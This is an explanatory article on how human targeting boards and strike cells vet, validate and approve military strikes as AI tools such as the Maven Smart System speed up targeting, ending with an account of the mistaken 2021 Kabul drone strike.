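# Targeting boards and strike cells as human checkpoints in AI-assisted military targeting

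## How an attack is decided and where AI enters

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack, with which weapon and for what purpose. In a modern force, intelligence analysts propose targets, weapons specialists and lawyers advise, and an officer with the legal power to order the attack, called the target engagement authority, approves or refuses it. These people usually meet on a schedule, as a targeting board, to consider attacks planned ahead. When a target has just appeared, they work side by side in an operations room, as a strike cell, and may have only minutes to decide. Over the past decade, armed forces have added AI systems that now find, rank and recommend many of the targets that boards and cells see.

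### The targeting cycle

American doctrine divides targeting into six phases, according to a student guide from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. They begin with the commander's objectives and the "end state", meaning the situation that should exist when the operation is over. For example, the objective might be to stop an enemy from firing missiles at ships in a strait.

Target development and prioritisation come next. Analysts work out what the missile force depends on (launchers, fuel stores, radars, a headquarters), collect evidence on each, and put forward the ones most worth attacking in a formal proposal called a target nomination. Staff then vet the nomination by checking that the intelligence behind it is accurate and current. They also validate it by checking that the attack would serve the mission and that the law and the rules of engagement (the force's own orders on when it may fire)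 allow it. As part of this work, they compare the target with the no-strike list, a register of schools, hospitals and other protected places.

In the third phase, capabilities analysis, specialists called weaponeers match each target with a suitable munition. They also use a set method to forecast civilian harm, and this forecast is called the collateral damage estimate. The commander then decides which targets to attack and assigns forces to them. The units plan and carry out their missions. In the last phase, assessment, analysts judge whether the attack did what the commander wanted. If the radar is still working, it goes back on the list, which is why diagrams in doctrine show the process as a circle.

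Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* sets out defence journalist Shashank Joshi's account of the same process, which describes it by who does the work. A commander asks for options. An intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets, along with the no-strike lists. A weaponeer pairs targets with munitions, and a lawyer tells the commander what the consequences of various strikes would be. A plans directorate turns the database into a war plan, which operations staff use to write the orders that send aircraft out. The lawyer in this account advises but does not decide. The database may be much older than the war, so an entry that was correct when an analyst wrote it can be wrong by the time a pilot acts on it, unless someone rechecks it in between.

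### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

Staff sometimes have to go through the targeting cycle quickly. Deliberate targeting deals with targets that they already know about and can schedule, usually for the following days, such as the fuel store in the example, which will still be there tomorrow. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that the plan left out because nobody knew of them or chose them in time, and it is normally part of the current day's operations. A classic example is a launcher that drives out of a tunnel and will be gone in twenty minutes.

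In their joint targeting doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) give dynamic targeting its own series of steps, beginning with "find". The questions are much the same as for a planned target (what it is, whether it may be attacked, with what, and who else is nearby), but a few people have to answer them almost at once. The same object can be either kind of target, depending on how the attack is planned. For example, a bridge that staff have studied for a year becomes a dynamic target if an enemy column unexpectedly starts to cross it and the commander wants it destroyed immediately.

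### The three legal duties

This checking serves military efficiency, since bombing an empty building wastes a weapon. It also helps meet three duties under the law of armed conflict, set out in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977). The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts the core of the three duties as customary law.

Distinction means that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. A building is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it would bring a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. Because the test depends on current circumstances, a database that still lists a building as a barracks is out of date if the building now houses a school.

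Even when a target is lawful, the proportionality rule prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The collateral damage estimate puts a figure on the expected harm, but there is no formula for weighing that harm against the advantage. A person has to judge the value of the advantage and whether the harm is excessive.

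The duty of precautions in attack requires those who plan and decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is what they think it is. They must also choose weapons and timing that spare civilians where they can, give warning where circumstances permit, and call the attack off if they turn out to be wrong. What is feasible depends on the time and information they have, and AI changes both.

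### What an AI decision-support system is

Software has helped with targeting for decades. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Such a program follows written rules and always produces the same output from the same input. Newer systems extract statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and it is often hard to trace how they get from input to output. An AI decision-support system uses these newer techniques to analyse data and give people information, rankings or recommendations. It does not release a weapon, unlike an autonomous weapon system, which selects and attacks targets without further human input once someone has activated it.

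Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that the word "support" implies that the software strengthens the human role, when in some uses it may reduce that role.

### How the Maven Smart System developed

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled targeting platform. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) recounts its history, drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. It began when Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel at the Pentagon, wanted AI to help process drone video. A colleague paid a start-up $120,000 for a demonstration model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. The demonstration won approval for Project Maven in April 2017.

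The first users, special operations troops in Somalia, found the software useless and disconnected it. A contractor later helped them get some value from it, and during one live raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. More than half of the software's detections in these earliest deployments were wrong, though that figure is no guide to the present system. Google, an early partner, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, built the platform that became the Maven Smart System.

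In 2020, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing Maven for direct use in targeting. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the corps used it to pass the locations of possible targets, which it cautiously called "points of interest", to Ukrainian forces. All the US services now use Maven, and NATO bought a version in 2025. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. The war with Iran, which began at the end of February, drove much of that growth.

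### What it produces at each stage

Most public knowledge of how the platform works comes from Palantir's documents and demonstrations, official talks and Manson's interviews. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, brings these sources together. They are good evidence of what the software can do, but weaker evidence of how tired staff use it in a war.

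During target development, computer-vision models scan satellite images or drone video and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a potential target. Each detection has a label that a human analyst is supposed to confirm or correct. The platform then places detections on a single map with radar, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Before that, analysts carried information between systems by hand, sometimes as printouts.

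The platform also appears to rank targets. Futurism's *Killer Claude* relays an account from *The Washington Post*'s sources, who described a system that gave precise coordinates for missile strikes in Iran and prioritised them by importance. An analyst can check a box around a vehicle against the picture, but a ranking includes a judgement about what matters to the campaign, and a reviewer would need to know the basis for that judgement to check it.

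For capabilities analysis, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike a chosen target, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike from the same screen and watch the result through the sensor feeds. According to Defense One, Maven also helps assess the damage afterwards. The remaining step is the commander's decision, where Defense Department policy still requires humans to select every target.

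### The language model inside Maven

Since 2024 the platform has also included large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. Users can ask questions in ordinary English, have the software analyse uploaded documents, and build assistants for particular jobs. A former technology chief of the programme told Manson that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections, help analysts interpret what an enemy intends, and develop possible courses of action.

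For the first part of the Iran war the model was Anthropic's Claude, and accounts of its role conflict. The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Futurism, reported that the Pentagon used Claude to select targets. Scientific American described its job as summarising information. Defense One, relying on Joshi, holds that Claude gave no targeting recommendations directly and worked as a sophisticated interface to Maven's other parts. It argues this partly on the grounds that Maven's functions for fusing data and assessing damage are older than any language model. That is a good reason to think Maven could run without Claude, but it is weak evidence of what officers asked Claude to do once they had it. The accounts also differ less than they appear to, because a proposed course of action against a missile force normally specifies which parts of that force to hit, and an interface that presents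 one comes close to recommending targets.

Claude is no longer on the platform. Anthropic's terms barred the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed any lawful use, and Anthropic refused. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which obliges military contractors to remove its products from their Pentagon work. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's terms had always allowed Claude's use in Maven because people review and approve the strikes.

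No single model has replaced Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago", and compared how Maven's users liked OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. He said that the people who build an application choose its model, and claimed that the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men have an interest in a smooth transition, but they agree that other models have replaced Claude. The change matters to the people who review targets because, as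 Scientific American points out, every model fails in its own characteristic ways. An officer who had learned where Claude tended to go wrong now has to learn the weaknesses of several other models.

### The question

Sankar also rejects the idea that AI picks the targets, arguing that people run the targeting process and the software only makes them faster. CSIS similarly holds that the platform can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour or judgement. Defense One, however, concludes from a US strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, that the process now moves faster than people can validate what passes through it.

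Some Maven users also describe it in ways that are hard to reconcile with Sankar's description. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps during its work for Ukraine, agreed that Maven was a weapons system and expected all of it to become automated eventually. Another officer told Manson about agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." On paper, each acceptance was a human decision, but the officer's account raises the question of whether the AI remains a tool if people review every target before an attack.

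## How a targeting board checks and approves a planned target

Whether human review keeps AI a tool depends on what the reviewers check. In American and NATO forces, several groups check a planned target, and the targeting board comes near the end. By the time it meets, analysts have collected evidence on each target, other analysts have tested that evidence, and a lawyer has advised on it. The board spends much of its time on the plan as a whole.

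### Who sits on the board

The United States and NATO both call their main board the joint targeting coordination board. It is "joint" because it serves a force that combines more than one service, such as an army and an air force, under a single commander. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), that commander chooses the chair, normally a deputy, the head of operations, or the head of the force's air, land or sea component.

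The board's members come from the commander's staff and every component. Intelligence officers report on the enemy, operations officers on the fighting, and weapons specialists on what each munition could do. The commander's legal adviser reviews the choice of targets, and civil affairs staff advise on civilians and protected sites. Allies and other government agencies send representatives if the commander thinks it necessary. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want members with enough rank and experience to speak for their part of the force.

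NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) describes a similar board, which can include liaison officers from member nations and from the country where the operation takes place. The staff who prepare its work must include intelligence officers, operations officers and a legal adviser. They bring in others as needed, including a political adviser and a gender adviser, who considers how an attack would affect women, men, boys and girls differently. NATO wants a gender adviser to review targets before validation. The United States recorded a reservation to this, saying its own doctrine requires only the intelligence, operations and legal reviews.

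Under the American model agenda, the board meets daily. Members review progress over the past 24 hours, hear the commander's guidelines for the next 72, and go through each component's plans for the next 24. They then look at how the force will combine its weapons and surveillance, and turn to the list of targets last. The operations staff normally handle changes on the day of an attack, because the board deals with future operations.

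A targeting board normally reviews the prioritised target list and passes it for approval to the commander or an officer the commander has designated, but the commander can also let the board approve targets itself. NATO allows the same delegation, but has a higher body, the joint coordination board, authorise the targeting board's output. An American commander can also do without a board and oversee targeting directly, with help from the operations staff. So when an official says that a board approved a strike, the board may have made the decision or only advised the person who did.

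The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that the targeting board "should not become over-involved in tactical-level decision making". Staff are supposed to settle most disputes about particular targets before the board meets, and a working group of less senior officers can review the targets first. In NATO, the list passes through two working groups before reaching the board. This saves senior officers' time, but a board member may know a target only as one line on a long list and have to trust that someone more junior has read the evidence.

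### The target folder

In a hypothetical case, image-recognition software flags a two-storey building at the edge of a town. Vehicles gather at the building at night, and new aerials have appeared on its roof. Intercepted radio traffic seems to come from the same block, and an analyst suspects that an enemy brigade has put its command post there. A five-year-old entry in the military's database lists the building as an agricultural office. A clinic stands 60 metres away.

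The analyst opens an electronic target folder, which will hold everything the force knows about the target. NATO initially requires the target's identity, location, function and significance, and a description. Function is hard to establish here because aerials and vehicles could indicate either a command post or a civil defence office. The analyst needs evidence that separates the two, such as intercepted orders to fighting units.

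The analyst then works out what the enemy would lose. American analysts consider how valuable the target is, how soon the enemy would feel its loss, and how long the enemy would need to recover. If the brigade's staff could move to another building within an hour, destroying this one would achieve little. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* quotes instructions for commanders to also ask how the enemy is likely to react.

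According to the same manual, the folder needs at least basic notes on collateral damage and "intelligence gain/loss" before vetting. The second note matters here because bombing the command post would also end the radio traffic that led to its discovery. An intelligence officer who would rather keep listening can object at this point, even if everyone agrees on what the building is.

### Vetting

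During vetting, people who did not write the target folder review it. In the American system, the commander's intelligence directorate coordinates this review with national agencies. Popular Science names the CIA, the National Security Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, and describes vetting as how a target gets their approval.

In the example, an imagery specialist might confirm the vehicles but notice that half of them are ambulances. A signals specialist might locate the radio in the next street. After either finding, the folder should go back. The value of this step depends on the specialists having their own evidence, because an analyst who only rereads the first analyst's folder would probably miss both problems.

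The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* indicates that vetting is the rule for planned targets, although some accounts of the American system call it optional. It defines deliberate targeting as a process that results in properly vetted and validated targets. Even when a crisis forces analysts to shorten their study of the enemy's systems, they must gather enough intelligence to support vetting. The Joint Chiefs' *CJCSI 3370.01B* (2016), an instruction on target development, also sets a time limit for "expedited" vetting, which suggests that the usual answer to urgency is to vet faster. Vetting is not an absolute requirement, however, because American commanders must follow joint doctrine unless they judge that exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise.

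NATO removed the word "vetting" from its doctrine in 2021, on the grounds that vetting is a national responsibility, and uses "quality control" instead. Intelligence staff at least one level of command above the joint force coordinate a check on the accuracy of the evidence, drawing on specialists from the wider intelligence community. A target must meet the quality control standard in the operation's plan before it can join the list of candidates for validation. Nations may also run their own checks before they nominate a target, so an officer on a NATO board may be relying on a check that another country carried out using sources it has not fully shared.

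### Validation and the no-strike list

Even if vetting establishes that the building is a command post, the target still needs validation. In NATO, the operations staff lead this step. A target validation board, chaired by the commander or a delegate, checks the target against the commander's objectives, the rules of engagement and the law, and considers how credible the sources are. Intelligence and legal staff support the board, which can refuse the target or return it for more work.

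A validated target goes on the joint target list, which contains targets the force may plan to attack but has not yet been ordered to attack. If the attack is subject to conditions, the target goes on the restricted target list instead, and the staff must record exactly what the restriction is, how long it lasts and who may lift it. For example, the command post might go on the restricted list with a note that nobody may attack it while the clinic is open.

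The staff also check the no-strike list. In an American headquarters, the intelligence directorate develops and maintains it. In NATO, SHAPE, the alliance's military headquarters, is responsible for the process, and the software that manages target folders also distributes the list. Everyone who handles the folder can see from the clinic's entry that a protected site is close, although the entry does not protect the building next door. If the clinic opened last year and nobody added it to the list, they get no warning.

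Suppose a new intercept suggests some of the brigade's officers are working in the clinic's basement. The allies disagree about this kind of case. NATO gives almost the same example, an enemy command post in a hospital, and holds that the hospital keeps its protected status and cannot be targeted unless it has stopped treating patients. If NATO's political council or its supreme commander put the hospital on the no-strike list, removing it also requires approval at the level the supreme commander directs.

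The United States rejects that rule. In its view, an object is either a military objective or it is not, and a hospital used for military purposes loses its protected status even if doctors are still working there. The Americans argue that otherwise an enemy could shield a headquarters from attack by putting it in a working hospital. Germany recorded a similar objection to NATO's definition of "dual-use" sites, which serve both military and civilian purposes. Lawyers from different countries could therefore disagree about whether the clinic is a target. Under either view, the attacker must still weigh the harm to patients, and the law generally requires a warning before an attack on a misused hospital.

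Under NATO's rule, if there is doubt whether a normally civilian object is contributing to military action, the staff presume that it is not, so the agricultural office stays civilian until the evidence shows otherwise. The United States objected in 2021 that customary law contains no such presumption, though a 2023 revision of the Pentagon's law of war manual brought its position closer to NATO's.

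### The collateral damage estimate

Once the command post is on a target list, a specialist prepares the collateral damage estimate. NATO has no method of its own and normally uses the American one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) is an early public edition of the American method. It has five levels, and the analyst stops at the first one at which they find a way to attack that keeps civilians and civilian buildings outside the weapon's hazard area.

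At level 1, the analyst confirms that the force has positively identified the target and looks for civilian or protected sites nearby. The estimate could end there if the command post were surrounded only by fields, but it continues because there is a clinic nearby. At level 2, the analyst considers the size of the target and whether a general class of weapon, such as guided bombs, could hit it without endangering the clinic. At level 3, the analyst looks at specific munitions and might replace a large bomb with a smaller one.

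At level 4, the analyst refines the attack. A delayed fuse can make the bomb explode inside the building, so that the walls absorb some of the blast, and a different direction of approach can send most of the fragments away from the clinic. If the clinic is still in the hazard area, the analyst goes to level 5 and estimates casualties from how many people such a building usually holds at different times of day.

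The result can be badly wrong even if the analyst makes no mistake. If thirty displaced families have moved into the clinic, a standard figure for clinics at night will be far too low. That is why NATO describes the method as an aid to the commander's judgement, not a replacement for it. NATO also notes that the underlying weapons data and computer models may not be available to all its members, so some allies on a board may have to accept a number they cannot recalculate.

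The analysts need a qualification. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) teach them in a five-day course of about 40 hours, including 12 hours of practical exercises. The course syllabus cites a July 2024 edition of the method, so some details of the levels may have changed since 2009. France's joint doctrine centre, CICDE, has published its own manual, *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014).

The estimate also determines who may approve the attack. For each operation, NATO's political council authorises a level of collateral damage, and commanders delegate parts of that authority. If the estimate for the command post exceeds what the joint force commander may accept, the target must go to a higher target engagement authority. Some countries express the limit as a number of expected civilian casualties, called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value.

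The United States dropped that number from its doctrine in 2018, Defense Daily reported. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had been a human rights adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued that having a number forces commanders to discuss how much civilian harm is acceptable. The Pentagon replied that its estimates were rigorous enough without one. The two points are compatible, because an officer with a careful estimate of nine deaths still needs to know whether nine is few enough to approve without asking a superior. Commanders could use the cut-off to decide that, although it could never show that an attack was proportionate.

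### Legal advice, priority and signature

NATO wants legal advisers involved from the beginning, when analysts are still choosing possible targets. The advisers can ask for more intelligence, so they can test a folder as well as comment on it. For the command post, a lawyer might ask when someone last observed the clinic and how many patients sleep there. NATO requires formal records of this advice and of the decisions that follow it, especially during target development and when the commander decides, so there would be evidence if a commander attacked against legal advice.

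Each component then nominates the targets it wants attacked, and the targeting staff merge the nominations into one draft list in order of priority. The command post now competes with bridges, radars and ammunition stores for a limited number of aircraft and missiles, and it may get none even if it passed every check. The Joint Chiefs of Staff class such a target as "unscheduled", and a force can still attack it during the day if circumstances change. In that case it goes through dynamic targeting, which leaves less time to notice that the folder is out of date.

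When the draft list reaches the board, members can ask why the command post ranks above a bridge, or whether tomorrow's ground operation still requires the command post to be destroyed. They can also recommend removing it from the list. The commander, or whoever holds the delegated power, then approves the list, so one signature can cover many targets. In NATO, this approval is a formal order to the components to engage the listed targets.

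If the command post is so sensitive that attacking it would exceed the joint force commander's authority, NATO sends the target to a strategic board at SHAPE and then to the supreme commander, who can approve it, reject it or refer it to the political council. Nations can also run a separate review of any target they consider sensitive. A country's representative can refuse to let that country's forces take part, which may stop the attack if no other ally has a suitable aircraft.

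The duty to call off a mistaken attack continues after approval. If a pilot sees patients queuing outside a building approved as a command post, the approval does not justify continuing the attack.

### How European forces differ

European boards differ largely in the role their governments play. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a study for the London defence institute RUSI, concentrates on Britain. A British operation has a Targeting and Effects Directive, which defines what forces may target and who may take which decisions. Many of those decisions can be delegated to officers, but ministers and senior officials keep the most sensitive ones. The British equivalent of the person who signs for the command post might therefore be a politician in London.

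That arrangement developed during campaigns against terrorist groups, when a planned attack could take weeks to prepare. Tollast and colleagues argue that it would not last in a major war with hundreds of strikes a day, in which mid-level or even junior commanders would have to approve most attacks. British ministers may instead want to delegate less. An official told the researchers that pictures of the damage now appear on social media at once and lead to demands that ministers account for it. The researchers expect this to make ministers tolerate less risk. They recommend that ministers who are unwilling to delegate more at least set more precise limits in advance.

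A single board may include officers from several NATO members, so these differences can arise within it. An American officer might have authority to approve the command post as a target that day, while a British colleague has to call London before a British aircraft can take part.

### What software now does

Software already prepares or carries out part of almost every step. The table shows software's role in each step and how binding that step is for a planned target.

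| Step | Is it required? | What software does |
|---|---|---|
| Target folder | Yes | Flags possible targets in images; stores the evidence |
| Vetting | The rule in US doctrine; left to nations in NATO, which requires quality control | Gives reviewers access to the folder |
| Validation | Yes | Manages the target lists |
| No-strike check | Yes | Distributes the list; can flag protected sites nearby |
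| Collateral damage estimate | Yes | Models weapon effects and possible casualties |
| Legal review | Yes | Supplies the file that the lawyer reads |
| Prioritisation and approval | Yes, but the board itself is optional in US doctrine | Can rank targets and match them with weapons |

In 2021 NATO acknowledged that it lacked some of the automated tools for producing precise coordinates, matching weapons to targets and estimating collateral damage, and that it relied on its members' tools.

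Checking for protected sites is among the more promising uses of automation. A program can measure the distance from an aiming point to every site on the no-strike list and warn the user if any is too close. It can do this for thousands of targets and again whenever the list changes, which no human staff could manage. Tollast and colleagues report that forces can build civilian protection tools like this into their targeting software, but that it is unclear when or whether they use them.

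Such a tool can only find sites that are on its list. If the clinic is missing, the program shows nothing near the command post, just as it would if the post stood in an empty field. A board member who reads "no protected sites within range" needs to know whether anyone has recently looked at the area, or whether the program has only searched a database.

Britain intends to automate much more. Tollast and colleagues quote slides that its defence ministry showed to companies in March 2026. One principle for the new targeting network is "automation by default, human by exception". Another is that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". The researchers reply that this misunderstands safeguards, which take time because they are extra steps. The ministry has a point about looking up protected sites, since a program does that faster than a person with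 a map. Its argument is much weaker when a lawyer needs to know how many patients sleep in a clinic, because someone has to go and find out.

The pressure to automate comes partly from a shortage of capacity. *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, from the NATO-affiliated air power centre JAPCC, argues that the alliance cannot attack hundreds of targets a day with its current system. It proposes using AI and cloud computing to raise capacity more than tenfold without adding targeting staff. Unless the software also took over some of the checks, each person would have less than a tenth of the current time for each target.

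## How a strike cell authorises an attack within minutes

A strike cell often starts with little more than live video and a few messages about a target that has just appeared, whereas a targeting board has a folder to review. The cell works in shifts, day and night. Huntley, who advised special operations task forces as a US Navy lawyer between 2006 and 2016, describes this work in *Airstrikes, Civilian Casualties, and the Role of JAGs in the Targeting Process* (2022). Some attacks went from first sighting to impact within minutes, while planned strikes took weeks or months to vet.

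According to Huntley, the vast majority of American targeting in the two decades before 2022 was this fast kind. Distribution of the detailed manual for it, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), is restricted, so most public knowledge of the cells comes from former members, short passages of doctrine, and investigations of strikes that went wrong.

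### Who works in the cell

The cell has most of the specialists who would sit on a board, but they work on the same target at the same time. Intelligence analysts watch the video and compare it with intercepted calls and informants' reports. A legal adviser and specialists in weapons and collateral damage work beside them, and the target engagement authority decides whether to attack.

The cell also needs a joint terminal attack controller, who talks to the aircrew and clears them to release a weapon. Controllers traditionally worked near the front line, where they could see the target themselves. During the war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, the American-led coalition had few ground troops, so it put controllers in operations centres. Air Force Times (2016) reported that they used live video to check the rules of engagement, keep friendly forces safe and clear aircraft to attack.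 Lieutenant General John Hesterman, who led the coalition's air forces, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the controllers also assessed weapon effects and possible collateral damage.

The Washington Institute, a think tank, found that these remote cells were sometimes slow to process targets. But they could combine data from more sensors than a controller in the field could, and they added another layer of vetting to each strike. A controller in an operations centre can see the whole theatre, but often has to judge the target from the same video as everyone else in the room.

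### From the first report to the impact

Suppose a drone crew reports that the missile launcher from the earlier example has left its tunnel and stopped beside a farmhouse. In American doctrine, the steps that follow are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, although a cell under pressure may do several at once.

The analysts first need positive identification, which means reasonable certainty that the object is a lawful military target. A long tube on a truck is not enough, because it could be part of a drilling rig. If the target is a person, the intelligence has to show that they belong to the enemy force or are taking part in the fighting. In a reservation to NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016), Italy placed positive identification at the "fix" step of dynamic targeting. That step comes early in the sequence, so a mistake there affects every later step.

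The required certainty varies. U.S. Africa Command treats everyone in its region as a protected civilian until its staff positively identify them as a military target. Before a deliberate strike, it also requires "near certainty" that the person or object in view is the intended target. "Reasonable certainty" is a lower standard, and neither phrase corresponds to a fixed percentage.

Other analysts watch the area around the launcher. They call this observing the pattern of life, and for a planned target it can go on for days. With only ten minutes, they can see whether anyone is in the farmyard now, but they cannot learn that children come home from school at four o'clock.

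A specialist then prepares the collateral damage estimate with the same method used for a planned target, but with only the intelligence and weapons available at that moment. Huntley warns that the method does not account for civilians who unexpectedly pass through the area, or for secondary explosions, which happen when a weapon sets off something else. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that a Pentagon investigation blamed explosives stored in a building for the deaths in one strike in Mosul. The launcher's fuel and warhead could endanger the farmhouse in the same way.

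Legal advice comes next. Huntley often contributed by asking how recent the intelligence was, how reliable its source was, and what connected the target to the enemy. Asking analysts for "specific and articulable facts" helped expose gaps in their reasoning. In this case, the lawyer might ask what evidence besides the tube shows that the truck is a launcher. Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, lawyers also help ensure that the right authority has approved the strike. They have no veto, and Huntley argues that a lawyer who arrives moments before a strike cannot know enough to give informed advice.

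The controller then confirms that no friendly troops are near the farmhouse and that no other aircraft will cross the weapon's path. If the target engagement authority orders the attack, the controller passes the clearance to the crew.

Anyone who sees a child walk into the yard should speak up at once, and the crew can hold their fire. Even after launch, they can steer a laser-guided missile away by moving the laser, if there is empty ground within reach. They have very little time. In the Kabul strike described below, the missile took about 30 seconds to arrive, according to a Washington Post account that Common Dreams (2021) quoted.

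### Who may give the order

A general cannot approve every fast attack in a large campaign, so commanders delegate the power to subordinates, usually with limits. The Los Angeles Times found that in Mosul, a man named Fadhil could approve strikes alone but needed further approval to hit bridges and other infrastructure. Expected civilian harm can also mean that a more senior commander must decide, as with planned targets.

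People disagree about how far down the chain of command this authority should go. In December 2021 The New York Times described Talon Anvil, a secret American cell that directed strikes against Islamic State. It worked in three shifts from offices in Iraq and Syria. The most senior enlisted Delta Force soldier on duty, often a sergeant, had the authority to order a strike, according to The Week's summary of the report.

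Wes Bryant, a former Air Force controller who directed strikes in the same war, rejects this account in the Lieber Institute's *U.S. Strike Cells* (2022). He insists that enlisted soldiers have never had final approval, and that a senior officer either approves each strike or delegates the decision to a subordinate commander. The two accounts may partly describe the same arrangement from different positions, since an officer can keep formal authority over a cell while the sergeant on the night shift decides in practice.

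Bryant also cites a 2018 Pentagon review of civilian casualties, which found that delegation "did not directly cause any increase" in them. This is evidence against the claim that junior decision-makers kill more civilians, but it does not settle whether they apply the rules, especially those on self-defence, as strictly as a general would.

### How self-defence shortens the review

American forces may strike in self-defence against anyone who is attacking them or has shown "hostile intent", meaning an imminent attack. The cell can then skip some of the usual steps. Huntley explains that these strikes often do not require a formal collateral damage estimate, though a trained controller on the ground may make a rougher one. The highest-ranking person present may also be able to call in a strike that would otherwise need a general's approval. These shortcuts make sense for a patrol under fire,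 which cannot wait for a computer model of the surrounding buildings.

The law of armed conflict still requires proportionality and feasible precautions. Belgium recorded a reservation to a diagram in the later edition of NATO's *AJP-3.9* because the diagram did not show clearly enough that this law continues to apply in self-defence.

American rules extend self-defence to partner forces if the president or the defence secretary authorises it. Huntley notes that several reports on civilian casualties found strikes in defence of partner forces especially dangerous in Syria, because often no Americans were with the partner force to check what it told the strike cell.

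The New York Times alleged that Talon Anvil called nearly every strike self-defence, even when the target was miles from any fighting. Bryant replies that a strike far from the fighting can still be self-defence, since a column of gun trucks can be closing in on friendly troops from miles away. Both Bryant and Huntley say that a car merely driving along a road would not justify a self-defence strike. Huntley would want to know, for example, whether its occupants had discussed an attack in an intercepted call or had just left a known bomb factory.

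Bryant is right about distance, but the answer depends heavily on how the cell reads other people's intentions. If the cell wrongly decides that a driver is about to attack, it chooses the wrong target and also gives itself a reason to skip checks that might have revealed the mistake.

### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Afghanistan, a suicide bomber killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Three days later, a strike cell trying to prevent another attack killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The cell was in Qatar, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*. Its commander, who decided to strike, was in Kabul, according to Lambert (2021), *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible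 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*.

In the 36 hours before the strike, the cell and the commanders at the airport received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats, some of them contradictory. Many mentioned a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in Afghanistan. The cell used up to six Reaper drones to watch a compound it associated with Islamic State. After a white Corolla stopped there, the drones followed it for eight hours.

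General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of U.S. Central Command (2021), gave reporters a timeline of that day. Khan (2023), in *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike*, added the analysts' reasoning from documents The New York Times obtained through a lawsuit. The table combines these accounts with what reporters later learned about Ahmadi's day.

| Local time | What the cell saw | How the cell interpreted it | What was happening |
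|---|---|---|---|
| 8.52 am | The car stopped at the compound, where a man handed over a bag | Contact with Islamic State; attackers had used a computer bag on 26 August | Ahmadi was collecting a laptop from his boss's home |
| 9.35 to 11.22 am | Three men visited a second compound and unloaded bags and jugs | Suspicious; intelligence arrived that an Islamic State cell leader was dropping off supplies | They were at the office of the American aid group that employed Ahmadi |
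| 2.00 to 3.47 pm | Men carefully loaded the boot | Explosives, judging by the size and the careful handling | Ahmadi was taking water home |
| Through the day | The car took an "erratic route" | An attempt to avoid surveillance | Ahmadi was driving colleagues to and from work |
| 4.51 pm | The car entered a courtyard, someone shut the gate and someone ran | Accomplices at a staging point | Ahmadi had come home to his family |

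Nearly everything the cell saw had an innocent explanation at least as good as the guilty one. People also handle heavy water containers carefully, and a driver dropping off several colleagues will take an indirect route. An observation supports one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. These observations looked incriminating mainly because the cell already believed that the first stop was at an enemy compound. What it saw later in the day added detail but very little independent evidence.

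The car stayed in the courtyard for about two minutes before the missile hit it. The cell chose that moment because the car was stationary and the walls might protect people in the street. McKenzie also feared that the car could reach the airport in moments. Yet Khan reported that one person told investigators new intelligence had just indicated that the expected attack would not happen until the next day. The cell went ahead because it feared losing the car.

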